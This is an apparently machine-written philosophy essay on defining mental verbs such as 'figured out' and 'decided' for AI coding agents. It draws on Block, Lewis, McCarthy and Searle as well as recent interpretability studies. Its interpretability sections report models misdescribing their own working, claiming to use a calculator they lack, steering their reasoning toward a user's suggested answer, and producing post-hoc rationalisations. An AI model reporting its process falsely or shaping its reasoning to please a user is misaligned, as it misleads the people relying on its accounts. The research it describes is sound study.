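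An engineer who followed Quine would instead report that the comparison failed, the file of tax rules contained the new rate, the agent's third output changed 107 to 108, and the tests then passed. All of this is true and checkable. The report doesn't cover whether the agent would have left the test alone if the rules had agreed with it, but the engineer can try that and add the result. For many purposes, such a report may be enough. However, Quine recommends replacing the old sentence because it has no behavioural equivalent, so the engineer can stop writing "decided" but can't claim that the new report states what "decided" meant.

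## Could two systems behave alike although only one of them figures anything out?

Geach's circle makes it hard to write down the behaviour that goes with a belief. But even if somebody avoided the circle and listed what the coding agent would output for every possible prompt, the list would still fail as a translation of "figured out" if another system could produce the same outputs without figuring anything out.

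Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that is supposed to behave like a system that figures things out, without figuring anything out itself. The paper is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all rather than being cleverer than other people, but its argument also applies to "figuring out" and "deciding".

### A definition built to survive the usual objections

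Block wanted to refute behavioural definitions of intelligence, so he first constructed the best one he could. He started from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If intelligence is defined as passing this test, the test can never be wrong, even about a machine that passed by accident. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass is better, but it still relies on the judge, and judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that picked out keywords such as "father" and returned stock replies in the manner of a psychiatrist. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without using mental terms, which he called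 an enormous concession.

Block's last change was to replace dispositions with capacities. On the resulting definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Someone who is paralysed, or who sees an advantage in seeming stupid, still has this ability, and so does a coding agent whose user has told it not to change any tests. We may have to mention inner states to spell out such an ability, because what a system would do depends on what else is going on in it. Block allowed this too, since he thought the definition would fail anyway.

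The definition also survives an example that seriously weakened behaviourism about pain. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain as we do but suppress every wince and cry. In the extreme version, they don't even talk about pain. These people have none of the dispositions that a behaviourist would list under "pain", so being in pain can't consist in having them. To answer the objection that nobody could test whether such people are in pain, Putnam added that scientists might one day discover waves coming from the brain, which he called V-waves, and learn to decode them.

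The super-Spartans show that the right dispositions aren't necessary for pain. The dispositions aren't sufficient either, since we can imagine a perfect pretender who shows all the signs of pain and feels nothing. But Block noticed that the pretender example doesn't work for intelligence, because anyone who could perfectly pretend to be intelligent would presumably have to be intelligent. He therefore needed a different kind of case to show that behaving intelligently isn't sufficient for being intelligent.

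### The machine that looks up its replies

There are a great many strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour, but the number is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers picking out all the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might give the ones that his Aunt Bertha would give. They record the chosen strings on tape for a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence. When the interrogator types another sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

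Block roughly estimates the size of the table. By one estimate, there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, though he admits that the number is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings of sentences, only some of which are sensible conversations. Block also describes a smaller version that stores a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's 50 sentences vary. By the same arithmetic, it still has to cover (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

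The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, so it is intelligent by the definition. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation.

We can imagine a table for the coding agent as well. If there are 100,000 different tokens and a prompt contains 1,000 of them, the table needs (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, entries, each of which pairs a prompt with the agent's output. One entry pairs a prompt containing "expected 107, got 108" and the new tax rules with the words "the test still expects the old rate" and the call that changes 107 to 108. If the rules had matched the test, the table agent would have left the test unchanged, because the entry for that prompt contains no edit, so it doesn't just change the expected figure whenever a test fails. It has all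 the dispositions of the original agent, but it only found a string and printed what was next to it, so if anyone figured out that the test was broken, it was whoever wrote the entry.

### What follows from the machine

If Block is right about his machine, two systems can have the same behavioural capacities even though only one of them thinks. In that case, no statement about behaviour or dispositions, however long, can mean the same as "the agent figured out that the test was broken".

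Block's argument doesn't imply that a thinker has to work the way we do. He asks us to imagine that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they had never been intelligent. His argument implies that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as intelligence, but it leaves open how many others there are.

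It also doesn't follow that behaviour is poor evidence. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. People who see only the games reasonably take him for a genius. When they learn how he does it, they change their minds without having to change what they mean by "genius". We normally judge intelligence by performance but accept that performance can mislead us, which Block takes to be part of our ordinary concept of intelligence.

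The machine also isn't evidence for or against paraphrases in causal terms. We have just described how it searches its tape without using any mental words, and that description is what persuades people that it doesn't think. Someone whose definition mentions inner states can therefore accept everything Block says about behaviour.

### Objections to the table

The most obvious complaint is that nobody could build the table. Block answers that nobody has to, because a translation must hold in every possible case. This seems right, but it limits the argument's reach. An engineer who only wants to replace "figured out" with a statement about what the agent does across a wide range of cases needs the replacement to work only for agents that exist, and none of these is a complete table. Block does try to show that the machine might be physically possible. For example, if matter somewhere in the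 universe is infinitely divisible, electron-sized creatures could do the recording. He also suggests limiting the vocabulary to 850 words, and points out that people misread sentences and get bored, so a machine that only had to match people could combine a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. But he concedes that these reductions only postpone when the table becomes too big.

The objection that the table covers only an hour is weak, because the programmers could prepare one for any fixed length of time. People have a limit too, since no one could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

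A better objection is that a system with limited memory that replies sensibly to almost anything can't be looking up all its replies in a table, so it must be doing some real processing. Daniel Dennett put a version of this to Block in 1978, and proposed adding to the definition that the system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The inference is convincing for actual language models, because a model with nine billion weights has nowhere near enough room for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries and must produce its outputs by some more compact procedure. But Block replies that adding Dennett's condition concedes his point, because the condition is about what happens inside the system. He also doubts that it excludes enough. A computer could in principle produce your side of a conversation by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It might need no exponential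 search, yet Block thinks that it arguably wouldn't be thinking, though he only sketches the argument.

An engineer also can't conclude from a model's limited memory that it figured out a particular answer. The model can't look up every answer, but its compact procedure can include stored responses to familiar questions, as the riddle about the surgeon suggests.

The remaining worry is that the whole argument rests on a gut feeling about a strange machine. Block warns in a footnote that such feelings are easy to manipulate. He attributes this one to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing, but admits he can't say what kind of richness intelligence requires. What speakers would say about a case is the right kind of evidence for what a word means, though it probably gets weaker as the case gets stranger.

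"Figure out" is more specific than "intelligent" because it implies that someone acquired evidence and came to believe something as a result. In the table agent, we could change the entry for one prompt without affecting the response to any other, even one that differs by a single comma. Nothing in the machine connects tax rates in general with expected figures in general, so it is hard to see how the tax rules could be its evidence for anything.

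### From Dallas to Austin

Two real models would almost never match in all their dispositions. But a single model can often produce the same answer in more than one way, and researchers can sometimes find out which it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have stored this completion during training, much as Block's machine stores its replies, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

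A model's individual neurons are difficult to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions. The team therefore used what the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model. It approximates part of the original model's computation with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a topic. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and drew a graph of how the active features raise or lower one another's activity on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, they checked it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original.

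On the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that favour naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to identify the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

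This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step. However, the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time. It seems to have partly worked out the answer and partly remembered it. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from among their successes, and report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

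The experiment doesn't show that "figured out" means more than behaviour, because a model with only the shortcut would probably behave differently, failing on small towns that its training texts never mentioned together with a state capital. The tracing adds evidence about how the model produced this particular answer. More questions about other towns can't quite settle that, since a model might reason from an obscure town to a capital and still have "Austin" stored for Dallas.

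### Written working that does not match the computation

The same researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. In the graph, one path estimated the sum while another determined its last digit, using features that were in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens), but the graph showed no sign of that method.

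The model's way of adding is a small real-life example of Block's Martians. It differs from the method taught at school, but that's no reason to deny that the model worked out the sum. It even contains a lookup table, as many people's arithmetic does. Unlike an entry in Block's table, though, the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is used in many different tasks. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and again when it predicted the year in a citation from the journal's volume number. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The example does, however, undermine the model's account of its own working. A behavioural paraphrase that relies on what the agent would answer if asked "How did you find out?" would get this case wrong.

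In other examples, the discrepancy affects whether the model figured anything out at all. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it getting the answer from the square root of 64, as it had written in its working. It can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one run it claimed to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. In another, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got a final answer of 4 by hand. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine, so its written steps led to the user's answer.

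The researchers confirmed this without looking inside the model. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's working on the cosine problem reached the new answer every time, while its working on the square root problem kept reaching the correct one. So a difference that isn't visible in one transcript can show up in behaviour when we vary the input. The researchers used the graphs to work out what to vary, but the example doesn't support the idea that "figured out" covers something beyond all possible behaviour.

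### Facts that a model never states

Putnam's super-Spartans feel pain but never show it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in language models, facts that a model encodes but doesn't express. They tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who a person is married to or which company makes a product.

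They needed one definition of knowledge that could apply both to a model's outputs and to its inner states. They paired each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and scored both. They measured how well the model knows a fact by the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They based some scores on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. In the terms used here, these scores measure dispositions. Another score came from a probe that they trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the model's inner activity.

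One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" came last. The correct answer had the higher probability in three of the eight pairs. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so it got all eight pairs right.

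Across all the questions, the probe measured 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best output-based score did. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 sampled answers. The share was 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

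To decode a super-Spartan's V-waves, someone would presumably have to learn the code from people who do show their pain. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mainly on questions that the models answered correctly, then applied it to questions that the models got wrong. This is sensible, but it assumes that the code stays the same when a model doesn't give the right answer.

"Knows" may also be too strong for some of these cases. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and it ranked first because the other candidates scored even lower. A model that never produces an answer may also still have other relevant dispositions. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, this one gave "True" a probability of 0.98, though it did the same for "BMW Group". A prompt the researchers didn't try might bring out the rest. The models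 are therefore not super-Spartans, who lack the dispositions altogether. And because the researchers chose their definition of knowledge for their study, the results can't establish what the word ordinarily means. They do show that someone who judges a model only by what it outputs, or is likely to output, can badly underestimate the information it contains.

### Does the choice come before the reasons?

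Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, but several experiments suggest that they sometimes decide before they finish reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model can choose a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there changed the ending, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. An Alignment Forum page on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the mechanism with the engineer's two verbs: Claude "decides on the word" and then "figures out the sentence" that leads to it. The first verb seems fairly apt,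 because there were alternative words and one of them shaped the rest of the line.

For a coding agent, the more relevant choice is whether to call a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict this choice from a model's activity just before its first word of reasoning. Given one random case with a tool call and one without, the probe scored the first higher more than 90 per cent of the time in all four combinations of two models and two sets of test cases, and more than 95 per cent of the time in three.

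Being able to predict a choice doesn't show that it has already been made. We may know what a friend will order before he opens the menu, although he hasn't decided yet. In some of the test cases the list of available tools was empty, so it was easy to predict that the model wouldn't call one. The researchers therefore also took the average difference in activity between cases with and without a call, and added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. By their summary, this reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of the choices, depending on the model and the test. A similar intervention based on an unrelated distinction, between true and false, reversed none.

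In one example, the user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With the intervention, its written reasoning covered the same facts but concluded that the user must want the volume set, and the model then set it to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for question answering, where steering changed the answer and the reasoning that followed sometimes relied on false premises or failed to support its conclusion.

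If something like this happened in the engineer's story, the words "the test still expects the old rate" would be a justification for an edit already settled, and weak evidence of the agent's aim. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept intervening while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reversals show that the direction they found influences the choice, but not that the model's state before the first word had already fixed it.

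Other studies place the choice later. In an experiment described in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped small models partway through school mathematics problems and asked for the answer at once. Of the problems that the models eventually got right, they could answer fewer than 4 per cent after the first step. *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that can act or abstain, reports that the decision "crystallizes late" in the written reasoning. The timing may differ because a model can often tell from the prompt whether a tool fits the request, but the answer to a mathematics problem depends on intermediate results that it doesn't have yet.

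A probe can also detect something other than the model's decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates before it settles on one. They trained two probes on the model's activity just before it wrote the name of a wrong candidate, in cases where it later gave the right answer. One probe identified the name about to appear 96.6 per cent of the time. The other identified the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 18.6. Someone who trained only one probe at such a point could easily mistake the next word for the model's decision. With a different model, multiple-choice exam questions and another kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues say they can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

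All of these experiments are evidence about when models decide. We understand that question, which suggests that "decided to call the tool" means more than that the output contained the call. If that were all it meant, the decision could never come before the call. A behaviourist can do better by saying that a model has decided as soon as it would make the same choice if we stopped it and asked, which is close to what the experiment with the mathematics problems measured. But this has the same defect as asking the silent agent whether anything was wrong with the test, since the question may itself cause the choice.

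## Can the verbs be defined together by the causes and effects of inner states?

The behaviourists translated mental verbs one at a time, so they could not avoid the circle Geach identified, in which defining belief requires mentioning desire and defining desire requires mentioning belief. The American philosopher David Lewis showed how to define all the verbs at once. In such a functional definition, a mental state is whatever state has certain causes and effects and interacts with other states in certain ways.

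### A murder story with three unknown names

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagines a detective telling an audience that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, and the detective doesn't explain them, but they understand him because X is whoever did the things the story ascribes to X. If they later learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

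The detective could have left out the names and begun, "There are three people such that the first was once Body's partner ..." This version is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) notes that a theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same conclusions, as long as those conclusions don't contain the new names. Anyone who wants the theory only for such conclusions therefore loses nothing by dropping the names.

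Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, with mental words in place of X, Y and Z. The story consists of the platitudes that everybody knows about minds. Most have roughly the form "someone who is in these mental states and receives this stimulus tends to go into those mental states and make those movements". Since some platitudes may be wrong, he requires only that most be true.

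### The method applied to the coding agent

A very small theory of this kind is enough for the engineer's story. Let *d* be the state of detecting that the test is out of date, *w* the state of wanting the tests to agree with the tax rules, and *r* the state of deciding to repair the test.

1. If a comparison fails and the program's figure is the one that fits the tax rules, this tends to cause *d*.
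2. A message that reports a failing test tends to cause *w*.
3. *d* and *w* together tend to cause *r*, and neither does so alone.
4. *r* tends to cause commands that change the expected figure until it fits the rules.
5. If the prompt ends with "What was wrong?", *d* tends to cause the output "The test is out of date".

Call the whole list T[*d*, *w*, *r*]. Replacing the three names with variables gives T[*x*, *y*, *z*], in which the third line reads "*x* and *y* together tend to cause *z*, and neither does so alone". No mental word is left. The Ramsey sentence and the definition are then:

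∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* T[*x*, *y*, *z*]

⟨*d*, *w*, *r*⟩ = the one triple ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩ such that T[*x*, *y*, *z*]

In words, there are three states that stand in these relations, and *d*, *w* and *r* are the first, second and third. The engineer's sentence becomes: "The test was out of date. The agent has three inner states that satisfy T. It was not in the first when the run began, it then entered the first, and the first and second together put it in the third."

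The definition is not circular, because it works like a pair of equations. If *a* + *b* = 10 and *a* − *b* = 2, neither equation alone gives the value of *a*, but together they determine both numbers. Similarly, *d* and *w* each appear in the description of what the other does, but the whole list describes them by their relations to prompts, outputs and each other.

The definition also handles the agent whose user wrote "Don't change any tests". The instruction prevents *w*, so the agent never reaches *r* and makes no edit, but it can still be in *d*. We don't need to list every other string that would have the same effect, such as "The quality team owns that folder". The list gives one typical cause of *w*, and once we have found the state that fits the list, we can find out by experiment what else turns it on or off. Because *d* is a state the agent enters at a certain time, a claim about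 *d* concerns the actual run, not a rerun.

The paraphrase is causal rather than behavioural because it requires inner states with separate effects that combine. A complete lookup table for the agent would give the right outputs but have no state that fits line 3.

To find out what *d* is in a real agent, researchers would have to look for something that fits the list and then interfere with it, much as Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas. Because an agent's own output goes back into its prompt, *d* might be a sentence there, such as "the test still expects the old rate", rather than a pattern of activity in the network. An engineer could check by deleting the sentence before the agent's next step. If the agent makes the edit anyway, the sentence was not needed, and either something else plays the role of *d* or nothing does.

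Lewis insists that only one triple may satisfy the theory. If two do, the names refer to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two. In his 1970 paper he argues that scientists can reasonably hope for theories that only one set of things satisfies. This hope seems less reasonable for neural networks, which often reach the same answer by two routes at once, as with "Austin". The engineer can drop the requirement and say that the agent detected the fault if it was in *any* state that fills the first place. The paraphrase still works, although "detecting" no longer names one particular state.

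### Elimination or vindication?

Lewis treats the idea that "figured out" and "decided" are already defined by the causes and effects of inner states as a working hypothesis, and admits that he hasn't tested it. He claims that words for mental states mean what they would have meant if someone had invented beliefs and desires as a theory to explain people's movements, though he doesn't think anyone did. His evidence is that many people have found behaviourism plausible. If platitudes about mental states define these words, then it is true by definition that either there are no pains and beliefs or most of the platitudes are correct. This would explain why some links between mind and behaviour feel like matters of meaning.

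His mental words also "stand or fall together". If nothing in the agent comes close to satisfying the theory, it has no beliefs or desires and makes no decisions. So an engineer who says the agent "decided" is committed to a good deal about what else is going on in it.

On this method, mental words can always be replaced by their definitions, so in one sense we could do without them. But Lewis would rather call the method a vindication of these words, because defining them shows that there was never a good reason to avoid them. If his definitions are right and the agent satisfies them, it literally detected the fault and decided to repair the test. An engineer who wants to mean nothing mental may not like this result, because the paraphrase makes the same claim without the mental words.

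### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wants definitions that apply to machines, but he rejects behavioural ones because one mental state can prevent another from showing. For example, he might think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also imagines a determined behaviourist trying to understand a computer, who would get nowhere by defining each of its qualities by behaviour. The behaviourist would make progress only by assuming a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure together, and checking what follows.

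McCarthy therefore defines belief by a machine's structure. Let B(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. An engineer can write down such a B for one particular machine. McCarthy thinks that nobody can write down a single B for all machines, so he gives conditions for judging a proposed B. He writes β(W, M, B) to mean that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. Under a good B, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, its beliefs are fairly consistent and change sensibly as information comes in, and it does what it believes will achieve its goals. A good B also ascribes only as many beliefs as are needed to account for what the machine does, so a stone has none. If several B's are about equally good, the machine believes whatever they all agree on.

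McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three beliefs, one for each of its states: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". He ascribes no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs. The quoted sentences are in our language, and the thermostat doesn't need a concept of "too cold". McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke.

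Ascribing beliefs and aims to the heating controls did help when his own house was too hot upstairs. One possibility was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the flow of water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

McCarthy's definition refers to inner states, but it isn't purely causal. "Consequence" and "consistent" describe relations between sentences, so they apply to states only once we have assigned sentences to them. His account of deliberate action comes closer to causal terms. McCarthy calls an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To make sense of this, we need a simplified model in which we can change one quantity and leave the others alone. For example,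 two ski instructors who argue about whether a pupil would have fallen if he had bent his knees share a rough theory of skiing, and their question has an answer within that theory. For the engineer, the model might contain just *d*, *w* and the edit. But there may well be no way to change one belief in a network and nothing else, in which case "would have decided otherwise" has a definite meaning in the model and only a loose one for the machine.

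### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle later called McCarthy's claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues against such claims with a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the batches a story and questions about it, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer program would do, yet he understands none of the Chinese.

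Searle's argument goes further than Block's argument about the lookup table. He claims that no program is enough for understanding, whatever its inner steps, and stresses that this is more than the point that different processes can have the same inputs and outputs. If he is right, a functional definition also fails whenever a program can supply the states it requires. He grants that we say a door "knows" when to open, but thinks we say so because our tools serve our purposes.

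The usual answer is that the man is only one part of the system. Searle replies that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and still not understand. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answers with Stevenson's story, casting the man as Mr Hyde and the process he carries out as Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if he meets the other conditions for understanding. The fact that one process in a head lacks an ability doesn't show that another process in the same head lacks it. This seems a fair reply to the argument from memorising, though it gives no reason to think that Jekyll does understand.

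McCarthy ascribes beliefs to thermostats but denies that he sees them in every telephone and light switch. He says we should ascribe beliefs only where they are the best way to express what somebody knows, as when we tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". He compares ascribing beliefs to a thermostat to counting 0 and 1 as numbers, although we would need no number system if sets never had more than one member.

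By McCarthy's own standard, however, it is doubtful that we can legitimately ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. He calls an ascription legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". Someone who believes a room is too hot may open a window, take off a jumper or complain, but we can expect only one signal to the furnace from the thermostat. The coding agent meets the standard much better, since detecting the fault can affect its edits, its answers and its choice of what to read next.

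### Definitions that engineers can test

More recently, AI researchers have written definitions using causal models, which represent a situation as a set of variables and let us calculate what would happen if we changed one of them.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule that links each input to an output, or to a probability for each output. Suppose that *k* describes how a system's outputs affect the world, and that π(*k*) is the policy the system would have if *k* were the case. Simplified, the definition is:

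The system is an agent if π(*k*) ≠ π(*k*′) for some *k* and *k*′.

If somebody rewires a thermostat so that its "on" signal starts a cooler, it still sends "on" when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its manufacturer would have built it differently for a house wired that way, so the thermostat and the manufacturer together do adapt. The coding agent is similar. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so if edits to tests began to have harmful effects that never showed up in its prompts, it would carry on as before. But if its developers had trained it in an environment where such edits always failed, it would probably have learned a different policy. Whether the definition covers the coding agent therefore depends on whether we count its training as part of the system.

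Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). A system believes something, on their account, if it acts as though it had observed that it was true. Let D be the system's actual output, D(φ) its output if φ were true and it observed this, and D(¬φ) its output if φ were false and it observed that. The system responds to φ if D(φ) ≠ D(¬φ). If it responds to φ, then:

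The system believes φ if D = D(φ).

Let φ be "the test is out of date". In the actual run, the agent edits the test. In a second run, a reliable notice in the prompt says that the test is out of date, and the agent edits the test again. In a third run, the test is correct and the notice says so, and the agent edits the tax code instead. The second and third outputs differ, so the agent responds to φ, and the first matches the second, so it believes φ. An agent that rewrites the expected figure after every failure would do so in all three runs. It doesn't respond to φ, so it can't be credited with the belief even if its edit happens to be right.

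Ward's definition does not settle what the silent agent has found out, though, because the agent's output may be the same in all three runs regardless. Lewis's definition could handle this case because it refers to a state inside the agent. Ward's uses causal models but compares only outputs, so it is behavioural, and a complete lookup table could satisfy it.

Intention needs a further ingredient. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and other colleagues start from the thought that we intend an effect if it is among our reasons for acting. If it were certain to happen anyway, we might as well do something else. Let U be a number for how well things go by the system's own goals, *a* the action it chose, and *b* an alternative. In simplified form:

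The system intends effect X by doing *a* if some other action *b*, with X guaranteed, would have at least as much expected utility as *a*: E[U | *b*, X guaranteed] ≥ E[U | *a*].

(E stands for the average value we should expect. The full definition also covers effects that matter only in combination.)

Suppose that a correct test is worth 10 to the agent, that making an edit subtracts 1, and that the error message doesn't matter to it. Editing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so it edits. If the test were certain to be corrected anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the agent wouldn't edit, so it intends to correct the test. If the message were certain to disappear while the test stayed wrong, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still edit, so it doesn't intend to get rid of the message. For an agent that cares only about the message, the results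 are the other way round. One observed edit can't reveal this difference, but engineers can look for it by arranging each guarantee and seeing whether the agent still makes the edit.

If a designer sets the numbers, however, the definition takes the system's goals for granted. If we infer them from the system's choices, we need to know what it believed its options would lead to, and that returns us to Geach's circle unless we work out beliefs and goals together.

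Much of the newer work closely resembles Lewis's method. Researchers start with a list of what a belief, desire or intention does, then look for a representation inside the model that does those things. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews several such lists. One, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, requires that beliefs be mostly true where we would expect them to be, fit together, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the system to produce its outputs. Another, for intentions, requires among other things that they can concern distant outcomes, that they end deliberation and that they resist reconsideration.

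The results so far are mixed. One early probe, trained to tell true affirmative sentences from false ones, failed on negated sentences. Later work found representations of truth that generalise better, but Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. They add that the lists may not separate belief from what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating something as settled for practical purposes. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent and plan the defence accordingly without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to follow the evidence, and they think current probes are too coarse to show the difference. Both count as belief under Ward's definition, since anyone who accepts φ acts as though it were true. Friedman and Duede propose combining studies of the model's internals with tests of its behaviour in many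 settings.

### Too liberal or too narrow

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued that functional definitions of mental states include too many systems or exclude too many. His example of the people of China, linked by radio and imitating the organisation of a brain for an hour, mainly concerned conscious experience. But he also raised a problem about inputs and outputs that directly affects "figured out". If we describe inputs as light on the retina and outputs as movements of the limbs, the definition excludes a language model, which has neither. If we describe both abstractly, as numbers, then almost anything complicated might qualify under some way of assigning numbers to it.

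The length of the list creates a similar problem. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people usually feel some discomfort when evidence goes against their beliefs. If the definition of belief includes this discomfort, a system without feelings can't have beliefs, but if the definition is loose enough, a chess computer has them. Lewis describes the general trade-off, which is that a stronger theory is less likely to be true of more than one set of things but more likely to be true of none.

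Lewis can answer part of the charge of narrowness, because the definition fixes only what a state does and he allows that different physical states may do it in different organisms. But he can't settle how long the list of platitudes should be. That depends on which ones ordinary speakers treat as essential, and they have had no reason to agree about machines. This counts against the definition as a translation of the ordinary verbs, but matters less if it is meant to replace them. An engineer can say, "By 'detected' I mean the five lines above, for software that reads and writes text", which clearly excludes the population of China.

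### Does rationality have a causal counterpart?

Donald Davidson's objection in *Mental Events* (1970) is harder to answer. When we work out what people believe and want, we try to interpret them as reasonably consistent and rational, and we revise each ascription in light of the others. Nothing in physical theory corresponds to this demand. Davidson concluded that there can be no strict laws linking mental states, described as mental, to physical ones.

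Suppose the agent changes 107 to 108 and then writes in its summary that the old figure was correct. We might say that it detected the fault but wrote a careless summary, or that it never detected the fault and edited the test for some other reason. We would choose whichever explanation made better sense of the rest of the run. According to Davidson, no causal fact settles which is right on its own, because "making sense" isn't a causal notion.

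Lewis doesn't need strict laws, since his platitudes only describe what tends to happen. If researchers found a state that fit most of our list and was active before the edit, it would be odd to insist that the question was still open. So the objection does little to weaken a definition written for one agent and one kind of fault.

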